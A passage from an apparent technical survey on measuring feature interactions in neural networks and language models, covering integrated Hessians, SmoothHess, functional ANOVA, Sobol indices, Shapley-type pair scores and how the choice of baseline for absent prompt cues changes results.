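Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivative in this formula is one entry of the Hessian, the matrix of all the output's second derivatives. It measures how fast the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature moves. There are two integrals because the method travels the line twice, once to score feature i (α) and once to explain that score (β). When a feature is paired with itself, the formula gains a term with only a first derivative:

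(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ

The scores form a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. Since Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ, every pair appears in two cells. Completeness of Integrated Gradients then gives two equations:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Γᵢᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Γᵢⱼ(x)

The first property is that all the entries in the matrix add up to the change in output, so each score has the same units as the output. The second is that each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score. Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ the main effect of feature i because it is what remains of that score after subtracting the feature's interactions.

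### A pure product, split four ways

For the product, φ₁(x) = x₁x₂/2. Applying Integrated Gradients to this function gives 1/4 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂, and the same happens with φ₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both equations hold, since each row adds up to 1/2 and the whole matrix to 1. But the diagonal gives each feature a main effect of 1/4, although neither has any effect alone, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0. The interaction contrast is 1, but integrated Hessians give the pair only 1/2, counting both of its cells, and assign the other half of the output to main effects.

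One might hope to fix this by doubling the pair's score, but the right correction depends on the function. Here are three functions that have an output of 1 with both cues on and 0 otherwise. (The third needs slight smoothing first, for a reason that comes up below.)

| Function | Interaction contrast | Integrated Hessians, both cells |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.50 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | 1 | 0.02 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 0.35 |

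These are the same function for cues that can only be on or off, but their scores differ because the functions differ at in-between values such as (0.5, 0.5). The contrast equals the average of the mixed second derivative over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), whereas integrated Hessians use only the square's diagonal. Substituting u = αβ turns the double integral into a single one, where the second derivative at fraction u of the way along the diagonal has weight −u·ln u. This weight is zero at both ends, peaks about 37% of the way along, and integrates to only 1/4. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the mixed second derivative is concentrated close to the input, where the weight is tiny.

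Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) made the main published criticism in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They define a pure interaction of a group of features as a function that depends on every feature in the group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. They argue that a method that scores groups of up to two features should assign a pure interaction between two features entirely to that pair. Integrated Hessians assign part of it to the features' main effects instead. For a product of powers, where feature i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents add up to M, the pair i, j gets a share of 2mᵢmⱼ/M² and feature i gets a main effect of mᵢ²/M². For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which is a pure interaction, 98% is assigned to the main effect of x₁.

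They propose two alternatives. The "augmented" version first computes all the single effects and pair contrasts directly, with the other features at baseline, and applies integrated Hessians only to the remaining interactions among three or more features. With only two features, nothing remains, so the pair's score is the interaction contrast, computed without gradients. Their other method, Sum of Powers, also divides the larger interactions only among pairs, not single features, and gives more to pairs with higher exponents.

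Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers treat a three-way interaction differently. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. With all three objects present, integrated Hessians and their augmented version both give the desk a main effect of 2/9 and each pair of objects an interaction of 4/9. Sum of Powers gives each pair 2/3 and the desk no main effect.

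Their paper explains where such splits come from. It expands the network's output around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers. The terms that involve every feature in a group and no others add up to that group's Möbius coefficient. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its features, while Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it fairer for Integrated Gradients to give x₁ a share of 100/101 in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ than to split the credit equally. This seems reasonable if x₁ is a dose or a temperature, which can take intermediate values. For a cue that is either in the prompt or not, the exponent is meaningless and an equal split is easier to defend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose.

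Janizek and colleagues' other reading of Γᵢⱼ, as an explanation of feature i's score, partly justifies the quarter on the diagonal. Feature 1 scored 1/2, and the matrix attributes half of that score to x₁'s own value and half to x₂'s, which is fair. The diagonal is misleading only if one calls it a main effect and compares it with the main effect in a factorial experiment.

Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, even when both methods are meant to measure pairwise interaction in units of the output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, computed the average interaction strength in one network trained on images of handwritten digits. They got 5.76 with the Shapley interaction index, 0.81 with integrated Hessians and 5.09 with the plain Hessian (in units of 10⁻⁴). The ratio of the first two is about 7, not the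 4 expected from the product example. Rankings of pairs within one method are safer to use than the sizes of the scores.

### Why the Hessian at the input is not enough

Taking the second derivatives at the input itself, with no line and no baseline, would be simpler, but it can miss an interaction when the output is saturated, meaning it has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose a network's output is the logistic curve applied to 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5, so that either cue is enough. The output is 0.007 with neither cue, 0.993 with one and almost exactly 1 with both, and the contrast is −0.98. At (1, 1) the curve is so flat that the mixed second derivative is about −0.00003, even though the cues are almost perfectly redundant. Integrated Hessians pass through the steep part of the curve on the way from the baseline and give −0.11 in each of the pair's cells.

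The XOR network of Janizek and colleagues has the same problem. Its output surface is flat around all four combinations of the cues, so the Hessian is zero at each. Integrated Hessians detect the negative interaction because the surface bends between the combinations.

Many networks have a more basic problem because their units use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which is zero for negative x and a straight line for positive x. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output surface consists of flat facets that meet at creases. Every second derivative is zero within a facet and doesn't exist at a crease. The unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the table has a contrast of 1, since it responds only when both cues are on, but computing its integrated Hessian directly gives zero for the pair. Completeness also fails, since the four cells add up to about 0.31 although the output rises by 1. The direct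 calculation misses the interaction because all of it is in the crease.

### Two ways to smooth a ReLU network

Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve that follows it closely:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

Their 2020 preprint mistakenly prints the exponent as −βx, which gives the mirror image of the intended function, close to zero for large positive x and rising as x falls. The network needs no retraining. Each crease becomes a bend, which is narrower for larger β. In the unit above, a large β gives 0.17 in each of the pair's cells and 0.33 in each diagonal cell, which add up to 1 as they should. A smaller β widens the bends, so the calculation needs fewer points along the line, but the smoothed network differs more from the original. The scores add up to the smoothed network's change in output, so it is worth checking that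 this change is close to the original network's.

Softplus alters every unit in the network, and these changes affect later layers in ways that are hard to predict. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2023) instead leaves the network unchanged and smooths only its output. It adds Gaussian noise δ to the input x, averages the network's output over the noise, and takes the Hessian of that average.

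The averaging has to come before the Hessian, because the Hessian at each noisy input is zero and so is the average of those Hessians. The averaged output is a smooth function whose Hessian can be nonzero. Torop and colleagues extend Stein's lemma to prove that this Hessian equals the average of Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ, where δ is the noise, Σ is its covariance matrix and ∇f is the network's gradient. To estimate it, one draws some noise, takes the gradient at the noisy input, multiplies Σ⁻¹ δ by the transposed gradient, and averages the results over many draws. If the gradient for feature 2 tends to be larger when the noise has pushed feature 1 up, the interaction is positive.

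The SmoothHess paper compared SmoothHess with softplus smoothing on a six-layer ReLU network that had memorised a toy dataset. The interaction in the four quadrants around the origin was 5, 3, 12 and −10, which average 2.5. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every noise level except the very smallest. The softplus version matched that average only over a limited range of β, which suggests that it weights the surroundings of a point unevenly.

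SmoothHess also has a setting that strongly affects its scores, the noise level. For the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature almost never reaches the crease, and the score is essentially zero. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.21, and one of 2 gives 0.13. The noise level determines how large a region around the input affects the score, and an analyst can set it separately for different directions. SmoothHess doesn't use a baseline. Its scores are second derivatives near one input, and they don't add up to a change in output. It solves the ReLU problem, but in a saturated region its scores stay near zero unless the noise is wide enough to reach the crease.

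*H-Sets* (2026) still uses the plain Hessian to search for interactions in image classifiers. It replaces ReLU with softplus, flags two features as interacting when their Hessian entry exceeds a threshold, and uses such pairs to find larger sets. The justification is that any subset of an interacting set must also interact, which is true of the function as a whole but not necessarily at one input. For example, the second derivative of x₁x₂x₃ with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, so it vanishes at inputs where x₃ = 0. The printed rule also has no absolute value, so read literally it would skip redundant pairs, whose entries are negative.

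### When the method fits, and what happens with words

Integrated Hessians are a good fit when the inputs can realistically take intermediate values, the output is smooth, and the analyst can compute the model's gradients. They also suit models with hundreds of features, because one pass yields a whole row of the Hessian, while methods based on coalitions need separate runs for each pair. Janizek and colleagues applied them to a network that uses 1,235 features, including gene activity, to predict how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Gene activity varies continuously, so its intermediate values are meaningful. The network had learned a strong negative interaction between the drugs Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which external data confirmed. The interaction was more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes.

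A word has no such halfway state. But a language model converts each token (a word or part of one) into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and Janizek and colleagues interpolate these numbers. Their baseline is the embedding normally used for padding, the filler added to make texts the same length. They score every pair of numbers, one from each word's embedding, and add up the scores. Each embedding in DistilBERT, the small language model they used, has 768 numbers, so the score for two words is a sum of about 590,000 terms, and large positive and negative terms can cancel.

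Their main example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" itself was negative. A simpler convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain why DistilBERT was right and the convolutional network was wrong. Other interactions are less intuitive, such as a negative one between "better" and "suited" in another review. The authors suggest that the training data may have been too limited or that pairwise interactions may not be enough to describe the model.

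The sign of an interaction is easy to misread when adjectives say the same thing. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four negative adjectives interact positively with one another. The model's confidence that the review is negative hardly changes as adjectives accumulate (99.81% with one, 99.84% with four), so each adds less than it would alone, and the positive scores correct for the overlap. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) objects to integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index because departures from additivity are good for detecting an interaction but hard to interpret as its effect. Its own method, Archipelago, first detects which features interact and then scores the group as a whole. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes this score as the effect of keeping only that group in the input. For the made-up redundant pair of authority claims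 in the first section, the score would be +22 points, while the contrast is −13. Both figures are correct, but only the contrast measures interaction in the sense used here.

For words, the integral runs through inputs that no user could type. Partway along the line, every word is a blend of itself and padding, which the network never saw in training. The score for "not" and "bad" depends on how the network treats these blends, just as x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ got different scores despite behaving identically on real inputs. The path doesn't have to be a straight line. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list alternatives that include paths through progressively blurred images and paths from a generative model, and they urge researchers to report the path along with the scores. A path that stays closer to plausible inputs would answer part of the objection, though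 it is not obvious what the plausible halfway points would be for text.

For two whole instructions, an analyst can add up the scores between every token of one and every token of the other, and the totals still satisfy completeness. But fading an instruction into padding also differs from what an experimenter does by removing it, because padding keeps the prompt the same length and removal shortens it. Some cues are changes in wording, such as the user's assertion in the African-language experiment. If the two versions of the message differ in length, there is no natural way to match their tokens and no obvious line between them.

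The output has to be smooth as well. A yes-or-no decision has a gradient of zero everywhere except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so the analyst must use the logit behind it. If an agent writes hundreds of words before it acts, sampling each word breaks the chain of gradients between the prompt and the action. Running the four versions of the prompt and computing the contrast avoids these problems, and works on models whose weights are private.

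## How does functional ANOVA split an output into separate and joint parts?

Functional ANOVA, like the comparison of four prompts, uses a model's outputs, not its gradients. It also needs a probability distribution over inputs, which for cues that are either on or off means specifying how often each one occurs.

Functional ANOVA grew out of the analysis of variance that statisticians use for factorial experiments. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, which divided the variance in a grid of results among the factors and their combinations. In 1948 Hoeffding extended the idea to functions of independent random inputs. Sobol arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 by expanding a function into many simple pieces and grouping the pieces by the set of inputs they involve.

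### Averaging, then subtracting

Functional ANOVA writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … 

The analyst builds the terms from the smallest set upwards. Each one is the average output with the inputs in the set held fixed, minus every term for a smaller set inside it:

f₀ = E[f]

fᵢ = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

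Here E[f | xᵢ] is the average output when input i keeps its value and all the other inputs vary. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + E[f]

The joint part has the same form as the interaction contrast, but functional ANOVA averages over a cue's possible values instead of switching the cue off.

The function f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ has two independent cues, each on half the time. The output is 0 with neither cue, 1 with either cue alone and 4 with both, so its average is 1.5 and the interaction contrast is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The average output is 2.5 when cue 1 is on and 0.5 when it is off, so the main effect of cue 1, measured from the overall average, is +1 when on and −1 when off. Cue 2 has the same main effect. The pair term is what remains of the output after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. The table also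 shows the anchored decomposition, which replaces each average with the output at a fixed reference input, here the one with both cues off. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) presents this decomposition alongside functional ANOVA.

| Cues on | Output | Functional ANOVA (constant, cue 1, cue 2, pair) | Anchored at neither cue (constant, cue 1, cue 2, pair) |
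|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 |
| Cue 1 | 1 | 1.5 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 |
| Cue 2 | 1 | 1.5 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 |
| Both | 4 | 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 |

With both cues on, the pair term is 0.5 in one decomposition and 2 in the other. Yet the interaction contrast of either pair column is 2, since 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The constant and the main effects always cancel out of a contrast, so the pair term must carry all of it. For two on/off cues this fixes the pair term completely:

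pair term = contrast × (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reference values. Functional ANOVA uses each cue's average, 0.5, and an anchored decomposition uses the anchor, 0. Switching a cue on moves it 0.5 away from its average but 1 away from the anchor, so for two cues the pair term is a quarter as large. The 0.5 measures how far the input with both cues on departs from additivity relative to a typical input, and the 2 measures it relative to an input with no cues.

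In functional ANOVA, each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. With cue 1 on, for example, the pair term is −0.5 or +0.5 depending on cue 2, and averages to zero. This property makes different terms uncorrelated. For any fixed value of cue 1, its main effect is constant, so the product of that main effect and the pair term also averages to zero. This assumes the cues are independent. If the inputs are correlated, the terms overlap and need a more general definition, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains.

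Because the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output. In the example, each main effect is ±1 and has a variance of 1, and the pair term is ±0.5 and has a variance of 0.25. The output's variance is 2.25, and the interaction accounts for 11% of it.

### Sobol indices

A Sobol index expresses such a variance as a share of the total. An input's first-order index counts only its main effect, and its total index counts every term that involves it. For cue 1 these are 1/2.25 = 44% and 1.25/2.25 = 56%, and the difference comes entirely from interactions. An input with a low total index is unimportant, and *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes that an analyst can fix it at a default value.

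We can estimate a total index without working out the individual terms. For cue 1, we draw a random input, redraw only that cue, and square the difference between the two outputs. Half the average of these squares is the combined variance of all terms that involve cue 1. In the example, the new draw changes the cue half the time, and the output then moves by 1 or 3 depending on cue 2. The average square is 2.5, and half of it is 1.25, as before. With 20 prompt cues, one random prompt and 20 variants of it contribute to all 20 total indices, whereas there are 190 pairs to test. Total indices can therefore show which cues deserve a closer look with relatively few model runs.

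For pairs, Hooker's superset measure, which Owen also describes, adds the variance of the pair term to that of every larger term containing the pair. It can be estimated by drawing new values for both cues, computing the interaction contrast between the old and new values, squaring it, averaging over many draws and dividing by four. Because the contrasts are squared before they are averaged, those with opposite signs in different contexts can't cancel.

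For the rule that requires at least two of three cues, if each cue is on half the time, the three main effects make up 75% of the variance and the three-way term the other 25%. The pair terms are all zero because each pair's contrasts of +1 and −1 cancel. The superset measure is 25% of the variance for every pair, so it detects the interaction that three of the four indices in the second section average to zero. Like every other measure based on variance, it doesn't show whether the interaction is synergistic or redundant.

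### A share of variance depends on who sends the prompts

The share changes if the cues become more or less common, even though the model stays the same. The table shows this for the same function.

| How often each cue is on | Variance of each main effect | Variance of the pair term | Interaction's share | Pair term with both cues on | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 11% | 1.62 | 2 |
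| 25% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 14% | 1.13 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 11% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.02 | 2 |

When each cue is present in 90% of prompts, most prompts contain both, so the pair term hardly varies. Cue 1 also adds 3 to the output in most prompts, because cue 2 is usually present, and functional ANOVA counts most of this as a main effect. If the two cues are equally common, the interaction's share of the output's variance never exceeds 14%, although the output with both cues is twice the sum of their separate effects.

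XOR has a contrast of the same size, −2. With each cue on half the time, its main effects are zero and the interaction makes up 100% of the variance. The interaction's share of variance is the fraction of the variation in the model's output, across a population of inputs, that would disappear without the interaction. It therefore doesn't measure how strongly two cues combine. The share is useful for deciding whether a simple additive summary of a deployed model is good enough, while the contrast is better suited to studying what happens when an attacker deliberately uses both cues.

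In the African-language experiment, the instruction to verify nearly doubled the effect of assertion. But when functional ANOVA is applied to the four pooled switching rates with equal weights, assertion accounts for about 70% of the variance between them, the instruction for 23% and the interaction for only 7%. These shares exaggerate the gap between assertion and the interaction because variance squares the terms. The interaction term is 4.9 points, about a third of assertion's main effect of 15.2 points. For one input, the terms themselves are more informative than their variances. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) likewise notes that Sobol indices measure global importance and don't provide local explanations.

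Friedman's H-statistic is a related measure that is popular in machine learning. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define it from partial dependence functions, which are the averages E[f | xᵢ] and E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] above, with the absent inputs filled in from the data. After centring each function to have a mean of zero, they compute

H² = Σ [Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ − Fⱼ]² / Σ Fᵢⱼ²

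where the sums run over the data. The numerator measures the pair term and the denominator the whole joint effect of the two inputs. With only two inputs, H² is the same as the interaction's share of the variance, 11% in the example. Now add a third cue that is on half the time and raises the output by 10. The interaction's share of the total variance falls below 1%, but H² remains at 11%, because the third cue isn't in the denominator.

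An interaction can therefore have a high H² and hardly matter to the model. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge this and suggest using the variance of the whole output as the denominator when only influential interactions are of interest. In a test on simulated data, *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) found that the H-statistic missed the true interaction between two inputs and ranked two other pairs highest, although none of the four inputs in those pairs appeared in the true model. Small denominators would explain this, since a pair with almost no effect can still have a high ratio. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) adds that, although H runs from 0 to 1, it is unclear which values count as high or low.

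### The terms are Möbius coefficients

A pair's functional ANOVA term equals its Möbius coefficient if a coalition's value is the average output when its members keep their actual values and the other inputs vary. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with this definition of value, the same equality holds for any set of features at any given input.

The result holds however the value function fills in absent features, as long as both sides fill them in the same way. The 0.5 and the 2 in the example are therefore both Möbius coefficients of the same pair at the same input, the first for a value function that averages over absent cues and the second for one that switches them off. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that, conversely, every way of writing a function as a sum of terms for sets of features corresponds to exactly one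 value function, provided that a coalition's value depends only on the values of the features in it and the full coalition's value is the model's output.

Shapley-type indices are different ways of sharing out the higher terms. The Shapley value of a cue is its own term plus half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every three-way term, and so on. With both cues on in the example, each cue's Shapley value is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 if absent cues are averaged over, and 1 + 1 = 2 if they are switched off. A pair score starts from the pair's own term and adds part of the larger terms that contain the pair:

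| Pair score | Share of each three-way term | Share of each four-way term |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Contrast with every other cue present | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap rows assume that pairs are the largest groups scored. The six scores differ only in how they count terms involving three or more cues. If a model has no such terms, all six scores are equal, so a difference between any two of them is evidence of higher-order interaction.

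Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) prove in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* that the variance of a pair term is proportional to the square of the pair's Banzhaf score when the cues vary evenly between 0 and 1 and the output is interpolated between the on/off combinations. For on/off cues that are each on half the time, the variance is the squared score divided by 16, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 in the example.

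Fumagalli and colleagues use a film-review classifier to show how much sharing interactions between words can change a word's score. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" has a negative effect by itself. Its Shapley value is positive because it includes a share of the strongly positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

Bordt and von Luxburg turn the sharing rule into a sequence of explanations called n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. These are ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 and the Möbius coefficients when n equals the number of features, since no larger groups remain whose effects must be shared out. The sequence corresponds to generalized additive models of increasing order. A model of order 1 is a sum of functions of single features, each of any shape, and a model of order 2 also includes functions of pairs.

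If a model is a sum of functions that each use at most n features, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all agree and recover those functions exactly. This holds for the marginal value function, which fills in absent features from the data without regard to the present ones. It also holds for the conditional value function if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the simplest case by training an additive model without interactions on census data and computing approximate Shapley values for it. The values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the curve that the model had learned.

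When a model has interactions of higher order than the explanation includes, different functions can produce identical explanations. On four small datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that additive models, which have no interactions, predicted fairly well, while a nearest-neighbour classifier tended to be less accurate even though it had interactions of very high order. Interactions in a model therefore don't always mean that the data require them.

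### Main effects and interactions can trade places

Functional ANOVA requires every term to average to zero over each of its inputs. Without some such rule, a sum of main effects and interactions has no unique reading. The example can be written in two ways:

f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·AND(x₁, x₂)

f = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2·OR(x₁, x₂)

Both give 0, 1, 1 and 4, but the first looks like two modest effects with a synergy, and the second like two large effects with a redundancy. The outputs alone give a fitting procedure no basis for choosing between them. The interaction contrast is the same for both. AND has a contrast of 1 and OR has a contrast of −1, so the total is 2 in each case.

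Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use AND and OR to make the same point in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. After they move everything a single input can explain into the main effects, what remains of each function is a multiple of XOR. The two interactions are equal in size but opposite in sign, with XOR coefficients of −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR, although the paper calls them identical.

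Their procedure for moving the effects, which they call purification, is simple. Write the interaction as a table, subtract each row's average and add it to the main effect of the row's input, then do the same for the columns. For 2·AND(x₁, x₂) with equal weights, the steps are:

1. The table starts with 2 where both cues are on and 0 elsewhere.
2. The row for cue 1 on averages 1. Moving this to cue 1's main effect leaves −1 and +1 in that row.
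3. The columns now average −0.5 and +0.5. Moving these to cue 2's main effect leaves ±0.5 in all four cells, which is the functional ANOVA pair term.

Centring the main effects then moves their averages into the constant, which gives the decomposition in the first table. One pass is enough when the weights are equal. Otherwise the procedure repeats, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that the remaining imbalance shrinks quickly. None of these steps changes the model's predictions.

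Purification has been applied to tree-based models. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude made it look as if the most expensive real estate was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification also noticeably changed the effect of one blood measurement, even though the training algorithm had fitted main effects before interactions to keep them separate.

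Purification also changed the interpretation of an earlier study, which had concluded that random forests are poor at learning interactions. The study had generated data from several formulas, with labels such as "synergistic" and "interaction only". After purification, every formula that contained an interaction had one of the same size, but the main effects were three times as large in "synergistic" as in "interaction only". The forests had done better at recovering interactions between inputs with stronger main effects, which is a much less pessimistic result.

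Purification requires weighting the inputs, so its results still depend on how common each input is taken to be. Lengerich and colleagues found that different weightings sometimes changed the purified effects dramatically. They recommend weighting by the true data distribution, which analysts seldom know. For prompt cues, this makes a published main effect hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how often the other cues were on.

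### Networks with only low-order terms

One can build a network that has no high-order terms instead of decomposing a finished network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so one can plot each feature's effect as a curve. *dnamite* (2025), a software package for such models, also supports pair terms, each a function of two features. A link function then turns the sum into the prediction.

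Adding pair terms brings back the problem of effects shifting between terms. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reports that this can lead to different interpretations from different random starting points, because higher-order terms absorb the effects of lower-order ones. To address this, the *dnamite* paper describes either fitting the main effects first and letting the pairs explain only what is left, or fitting everything together and purifying afterwards. The intensive-care example suggests that purification is worthwhile in either case.

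Designers also have to decide which interactions to include, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. To build a Sparse Interaction Additive Network, described in *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025), designers train an ordinary network, use an algorithm to search it for important interactions, and then train a new additive network with only those. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a random search that adds and removes terms during fitting, so the analyst doesn't have to specify them in advance.

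*NObSP* (2026) computes its terms from an existing network. It runs the network with all but two features set to zero, uses the resulting internal representations to extract the pair's joint effect by projection, and then subtracts the two main effects.

An analyst can fit an additive model to a large language model's responses to on/off cues, even though nobody can rebuild the language model itself as a sum of small networks. Boix-Adsera and Tessler predicted log-odds with a sum of small prompt cues, which is a model of order 1. Adding pair terms would make it order 2. The right order depends on the scale. If an agent acts only when at least two of three cues are present, modeling its decisions directly requires a three-way term, but a model of order 1 with a threshold reproduces them perfectly, because the agent acts whenever x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 1.5.

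## How much does the answer depend on the baseline?

Shapley interaction indices compare an input with versions of it that lack some of the players, integrated Hessians compare it with the starting point of an integration path, and functional ANOVA compares it with an average over other inputs. Changing the point of comparison can change the score, even if the network stays the same.

### One network, four baselines

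Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (b₁, b₂). The four outputs in the contrast are f(1, 1) = 1, f(1, b₂) = b₂, f(b₁, 1) = b₁ and f(b₁, b₂) = b₁b₂, so

interaction = 1 − b₁ − b₂ + b₁b₂ = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

This is the pair-term formula from the previous section, with the baseline as the reference values. Fumagalli and colleagues also give it for products of continuous inputs. The table shows the results for four baselines. In each row, the last four numbers add up to 1, the output at (1, 1).

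| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Effect of x₁ alone | Effect of x₂ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its baseline value, so "removing" it changes nothing and x₂ gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the same example for single features, where the Shapley values move from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that this mistake is especially easy to make with yes/no inputs, because the baseline and the actual value are often the same. The same problem arises in a prompt experiment when the reference prompt already contains one of the cues. The measured interaction is then zero because the experiment never varied that cue, so it is not evidence that the effects add.

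With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ falls from 2 to 1 while x₂ rises from 0 to 1. Reversing the direction of one change reverses the sign of the contrast, and reversing both restores it. In the African-language experiment from the first section, the contrast between assertion and the instruction to verify was +19.7 points. Treating the instruction as the baseline and its removal as the cue gives −19.7 from the same four rates. Readers can therefore interpret the sign only if the report states which level of each cue counts as off.

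Integrated Hessians give the pair half of the interaction in every row, so their score ranges from +0.5 to −0.5. Functional ANOVA gives 0.25 if each cue is on half the time, the same as the single baseline (0.5, 0.5). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this match holds whenever the inputs are independent and the function is multilinear, meaning linear in each input when the others are fixed. Networks are rarely multilinear, so the two can differ. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), that baseline gives an interaction of 0, while averaging over cues that are on half the time gives 0.25.

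### What an absent cue looks like

A prompt has no natural zero, so the experimenter has to decide what input the model gets when a cue is absent. For example, the cue might be the sentence "I am a professor of medicine" in a user's message.

| What takes the sentence's place | Question this answers | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What if the user had not written it? | The prompt gets shorter and later words move |
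| Zeros in its embeddings | How does the output depend on these numbers? | The network never saw such an input in training |
| Mask tokens | What if the model knew that something was there, but not what? | The token has this meaning only if the model learned it in training |
| An average embedding | How does the sentence compare with a typical input? | The average may resemble no real text |
| A neutral sentence, such as "I am writing from home" | Does the claim of expertise matter, or would any sentence do? | The substitute has an effect of its own |
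| An opposite sentence, such as "I have no medical training" | Does the model treat experts and laypeople differently? | The score combines the effects of two claims |
| Many alternatives, averaged | How does the sentence compare with what users usually write? | Effects of opposite sign can cancel |

Deletion often works well for whole sentences, because the result is a prompt that someone could have sent, but it works badly for fragments. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of the field "Age: 50". Removing the "5" leaves "Age: 0", an invalid value that can disrupt the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the importance of age. The method therefore omits the field's name and value together and leaves the instructions unchanged.

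Replacing a cue keeps the prompt's length but adds new content. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), a study of models that turn sentences into embeddings, describes replacement as a deletion followed by an insertion, and finds that it shifts the similarity between sentences less smoothly than adding tokens does. The substitute may also interact with the other cue. For example, if the substitute "I am writing from home" makes a later claim about a hospital textbook less believable, the measured interaction includes that effect.

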